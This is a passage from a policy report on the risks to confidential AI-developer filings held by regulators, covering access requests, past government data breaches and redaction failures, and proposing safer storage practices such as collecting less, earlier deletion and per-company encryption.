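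A 2006 regulation on environmental information presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions, although this presumption does not apply to investigations. The researcher could argue that it covers the energy figure because a model's electricity use reveals its emissions. The argument is rather weak, because power stations produce the emissions and the courts require more than a loose connection to emissions. If it succeeded, however, anyone could use the energy figure to estimate the training compute.

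Technology companies have already sought secrecy for similar data. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope persuaded the Commission to classify individual data centres' environmental performance as confidential commercial information, according to an investigation cited by Privacy International. Legal experts questioned whether the confidentiality clause complies with EU transparency law.

### Requests that people have made

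Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, successfully requested internal Commission papers about access to AI systems' source code under the AI Act. Euractiv reported on them in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*. The papers showed that the Commission's trade department had asked the department drafting the Act to make changes, and that a digital trade agreement had led the drafters to restrict when public authorities and outside auditors could see source code.

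Irion asked for the Commission's own papers on a proposed law, not a company's secrets, so commercial interests were less of an obstacle, and the public had a strong interest in learning who had influenced the text. Applicants have also obtained rules that already apply. *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024), a summary from the EU's human rights agency (FRA), covers a case in which the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing technical product standards. Private bodies had written the standards, but they formed part of EU law. That ruling could help people obtain standards that developers must meet under the AI Act, but not a developer's compliance file.

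The Commission sometimes delays or partly refuses requests for policy papers. In April 2023 another applicant asked for the trade department's correspondence on the AI Act. The Commission answered neither his request nor his application for review until August, after the European Ombudsman intervened. It found 14 documents and withheld all or part of four. Commission staff later told the Ombudsman that they had wanted to avoid harming sensitive trade negotiations, including talks with Japan on data flows. A post on EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, criticises the Commission for increasingly resisting requests and refusing to engage with applicants.

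Recent published requests have mostly sought information about how the AI Act works. Schmalenberger (2025) successfully requested slides that the Commission had shown lawmakers about its forthcoming guidelines (*AI Act presentation*). Schmalenberger also asked for the Commission's AI training materials (*AI Literacy documents*), and the published record shows that request awaiting review. Carvalho asked the AI Office which civil society groups had helped draft the Code of Practice and what they had contributed.

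No request for a model developer's technical documentation or for its answers to the AI Office appears to have been published. This may be partly because the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers only in August 2026. A request, a refusal and a review can together lawfully take 75 working days, or about 15 weeks, so someone who applied on 1 September could still have been waiting for a final answer in early December.

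## Break-ins, leaks and redaction errors at government bodies

Thieves and careless staff have both exposed business information that companies gave to public bodies in confidence. The threat of prison can deter an official from publishing a developer's secrets, but it doesn't stop a hacker from taking over the official's account or a clerk from uploading the wrong version of a file. The known cases can't show how often information is lost, because some thefts go unnoticed and agencies that keep their files safe don't make the news. But several of the bodies in these cases stored information in much the way that BIS planned to store AI reports.

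### Stolen company filings

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) receives listed companies' financial reports through its EDGAR system. Companies can first send a test file to check that EDGAR will accept the real one, and some test files contain actual unpublished results. The SEC (2019) alleges that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got past EDGAR's login controls in 2016, copied test files and passed them to traders in California, Ukraine and Russia. It says the traders traded before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October of that year and made at least $4.1 million.

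SEC staff detected the intrusion in 2016 but did not connect it with the trading. The SEC's chairman, who took office in May 2017 (Fortune, 2017), learned of it only that August, according to Clayton's *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* (2019). In its first public account, in September 2017, the SEC said it believed the thieves had not reached any personal data, but within two weeks it had found personal information about two people in a stolen test file, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Clayton Provides Update on Hack* (2017).

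The traders could profit only in the short time between the theft and the company's announcement. A developer's quarterly notice to BIS would have stayed valuable for longer, because it would have covered the next six months. A trader who read that a developer had postponed a large cluster could have sold shares in the developer's chip supplier before the news became public.

The hackers who broke into the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 2020 apparently had political motives. The agency approves medicines for the EU and was then assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech said in a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *EMA* that the hackers had accessed documents from their vaccine application. The agency discovered the break-in after noticing that a staff member's account was logging in at unusual times, according to DutchNews' *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign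 power, NOS source claims* (2020). The hackers had bypassed two-step verification. Gizmodo relayed a Dutch newspaper's report that they were Russian, had been inside for over a month and mostly wanted to know which countries were buying the vaccine and how much they were buying. The newspaper also reported a separate Chinese intrusion earlier that year, through a German university.

EMA said that the breach was limited to one IT application, but it exposed several companies' documents. In January 2021, stolen emails appeared online. EMA found that the emails were authentic, but that the thieves had selected and combined messages from several mailboxes and added titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. The BMJ, a medical journal, used some of the emails to report that EMA's scientists had worried about the quality of early commercial batches.

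A thief could treat a red-team report the same way, for example by publishing the page that shows a model failing a biological weapons test but not the page that describes how the developer fixed the problem. To correct the record, the developer would have to publish more of the report, including details it had good reason to keep secret.

### Regulators' mailboxes

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the mailbox of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and security experts, found in a report published in April 2024 that the hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge the digital tokens that show a user has already logged in. They entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

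The hackers could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The State Department noticed first because it paid Microsoft extra for detailed logs and had written its own rule to flag unusual activity. Commerce learned of the break-in from Microsoft. Stronger passwords at Commerce would not have stopped the hackers, who used a stolen key. Microsoft never established how they got the key, but the board concluded that the company should have prevented the attack.

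Fifteen months later, BIS proposed that developers send their quarterly notices to a single email address in the same department. Under the Federal Register notice, BIS could choose a safer channel for companies' detailed answers, such as those on how they protect model weights. But the emailed notices would have identified each company's planned training runs and clusters.

A later theft shows how companies may react. In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, discovered that intruders were using an administrator's account to read its staff's email. It told Congress in April that the messages contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had taken about 150,000 emails from around 100 mailboxes and had been in the system since mid-2023. Soon afterwards, it reported that JPMorgan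 Chase and BNY had reduced the information they sent the regulator electronically. The theft made the banks less willing to send files even though the law requires them to cooperate with their supervisor. A developer that files safety reports voluntarily could stop filing them after a similar theft.

### An archive that outlived its programme

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran an online tool through which chemical plants reported their dangerous chemicals, security weaknesses and plans for guarding their sites. These reports closely resemble an AI developer's account of how it guards its model weights. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder entered through a flaw in a remote-access product made by Ivanti. Days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's products.

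CISA noticed within days and took the tool offline. It found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything but could not rule out that they had seen the plants' files. The files were encrypted, and CISA said the intruder could not reach the keys. This probably prevented a much worse loss. CISA did not notify the companies until June, five months after the break-in. If a plant's security plan had leaked, the plant would have spent those months relying on guards and cameras that a thief already knew about.

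The law behind the chemical programme had expired in July 2023. CISA could no longer require plants to report, but it still held the information they had already sent, including workers' personal details dating back to 2015. CISA had some reason to keep the files because Congress might have revived the programme. BIS may likewise still hold developers' answers to its January 2024 survey.

### Three attacks on the European Commission

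The European Commission disclosed three break-ins in 2026. In the first, in January, attackers may have obtained some staff contact details from a system that manages mobile devices, and the Commission cleaned the system within nine hours (Insurance Journal, 2026).

CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, described the second attack. Hackers had tampered with Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws, and the Commission received the altered version through its normal updates. On 19 March the attackers used it to get a key to a cloud account behind the Commission's public websites. The Commission's security staff received their first alerts five days later and secured the key the next day. The attackers had already copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the websites of up to 71 Commission departments and other EU bodies. On 28 March an extortion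 group published the data.

Two days later, a Commission spokesperson said that the attackers had taken only data "already in the public domain", according to Agence Europe's *New cyber attack targeting europa.eu platform* (2026). CERT-EU found that the stolen data included names, email addresses and almost 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most of these files were automatic notifications, but some may contain messages from the public. The stolen key also gave management rights over other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had used it to enter them.

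The third attack is the most worrying for AI developers. The Commission detected it on 22 October and confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The attack disrupted several internal applications for about ten days, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). It was still going on a month after it began, and the Commission suspected a group backed by China, according to Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026). The first confirmed loss was the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, the Commission's online training site. The Commission has since suspended access to the site, according to Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in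 Cyberattack Investigation*.

No published account suggests that the attackers reached the AI Office's files, but in November the Commission still would not estimate the scale of the attack. A developer that answered one of the office's information requests in September therefore cannot yet be sure that its answers are safe, and it might not hear promptly if they were stolen. EU law required the Commission to report the March breach to the data protection supervisor because the stolen files contained personal data. Article 78 of the AI Act imposes security and deletion duties, but it does not require anyone to tell a developer that its training documents have been stolen.

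### Redactions that did not work

In 2023 the FTC asked a federal court in San Francisco to block Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Sony, Microsoft's main competitor in games consoles, had to supply evidence. In June the court published a Sony document in which someone had covered the confidential passages with a black marker, but the text was still legible in the scan. Reporters read that one of Sony's games had cost about $220 million to make and another $212 million, figures studios rarely disclose. The court took the document down, but news sites had already published the numbers.

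In September, unredacted Microsoft files appeared on the court's website. They described unannounced consoles, planned games and executives' discussions of possible acquisitions. The FTC denied responsibility, and the judge found that Microsoft had supplied the files to the court. The FTC's duty of confidentiality could not have prevented this, because its staff had not released the files.

FTC lawyers made a similar mistake in 2007, while trying to stop the grocery chain Whole Foods from buying a rival. They filed a document with black boxes over the company's secrets, but the text remained underneath, and anyone could read it by copying it into another program. Journalists learned which stores Whole Foods planned to close and how it negotiated with suppliers.

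BIS's advice to scan a redacted paper copy would have prevented the FTC's redaction error in 2007 but not the one in Sony's document. It is safer to delete the confidential words from a copy of the file, print that copy and scan it.

In August 2025 the US federal judiciary acknowledged attacks on its electronic filing system, which holds sealed documents. Several courts then told lawyers to file sealed documents on paper. If the FTC sues an AI developer, evidence that a judge orders sealed could still be stolen if the court's computers are not secure.

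### What safer storage would cost

In most of these thefts, one login, key or software flaw gave the intruder access to many people's or companies' information. Email made matters worse at Commerce and at the bank regulator, because mailboxes accumulate attachments and old conversations that nobody has decided to keep. A dedicated reporting portal like California's avoids that problem, but EDGAR and the chemical tool were also online reporting systems. Four ordinary precautions would have reduced the losses, and each would make a regulator's work harder:

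| Precaution | Where it would have helped | Cost to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Collect less | Traders could not have used EDGAR test files that contained invented figures | It must go back to the company whenever it has a new question |
| Delete sooner | CISA held some workers' details for more than eight years | It loses evidence and cannot compare one year with another |
| Read documents at the company | Inspectors visited chemical plants anyway and could have read security plans there | It needs more staff and cannot easily compare companies |
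| Use a separate system | Fewer of banks' secrets would have been in the bank regulator's mailboxes | It pays for extra equipment, and its staff work more slowly |

Collecting less detail would work well for training compute. BIS could ask whether a run falls between 10^26 and 10^27 operations rather than ask for the exact figure. A thief who also knew that the model had 10^12 parameters could then use C = 6ND to estimate only that it was trained on between 17 trillion and 170 trillion tokens, a range too wide to be of much use to a competitor. Officials would still know roughly how large the project was, but they would not notice a company moving from 2 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26 operations, which might be the change they wanted to monitor.

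Deletion would shrink the archive. If 15 companies each sent four notices a year, BIS would hold 300 after five years, but only 60 if it deleted each one after twelve months. The harm from a break-in would fall by less than that, because old notices are mostly less useful to a thief. Early deletion would also make it harder to punish a company that had lied, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil fine and would have destroyed the false report after one. US agencies also need the National Archives' approval for their deletion schedules, so BIS could not promise companies a date on its own.

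Governments would not need a large staff to read documents on companies' premises. If two officials spent a week at each of 15 companies every quarter, the visits would take 120 working weeks a year, which is the work of about three full-time staff. Those officials would be expensive because they would have to understand both AI and computer security. Their notes would also need protection from theft.

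An inspector who leaves a document with the company needs a way to prove later that the company has not altered it. A hash, which is a short code calculated from a file, would work because changing even one character of the file produces a different code. BIS could keep the hash and require the company to keep the document. A thief would learn almost nothing from the hash of a long report. If the file contained only a compute figure, however, the thief could find the figure by hashing all the plausible ones until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

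In 2006 attackers working through Chinese servers broke into BIS's network, according to The Washington Post. BIS replaced hundreds of computers, and for more than a month its staff could use the internet only on machines not connected to that network. Using separate machines is hard on a whole bureau but tolerable for the few officials who would need to read AI reports. Those officials could no longer email a finding to another agency, which might cause a dangerous delay if someone had just stolen a model.

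A separate system would still keep every developer's secrets in one place. BIS could limit the damage from a break-in by encrypting each company's file with a different key and storing the keys elsewhere, so that a thief who obtained one key could read only one company's reports. Officials comparing companies would then need several keys. BIS would also have to record who used each key, because encryption does not stop an official who is entitled to open a file from copying it.
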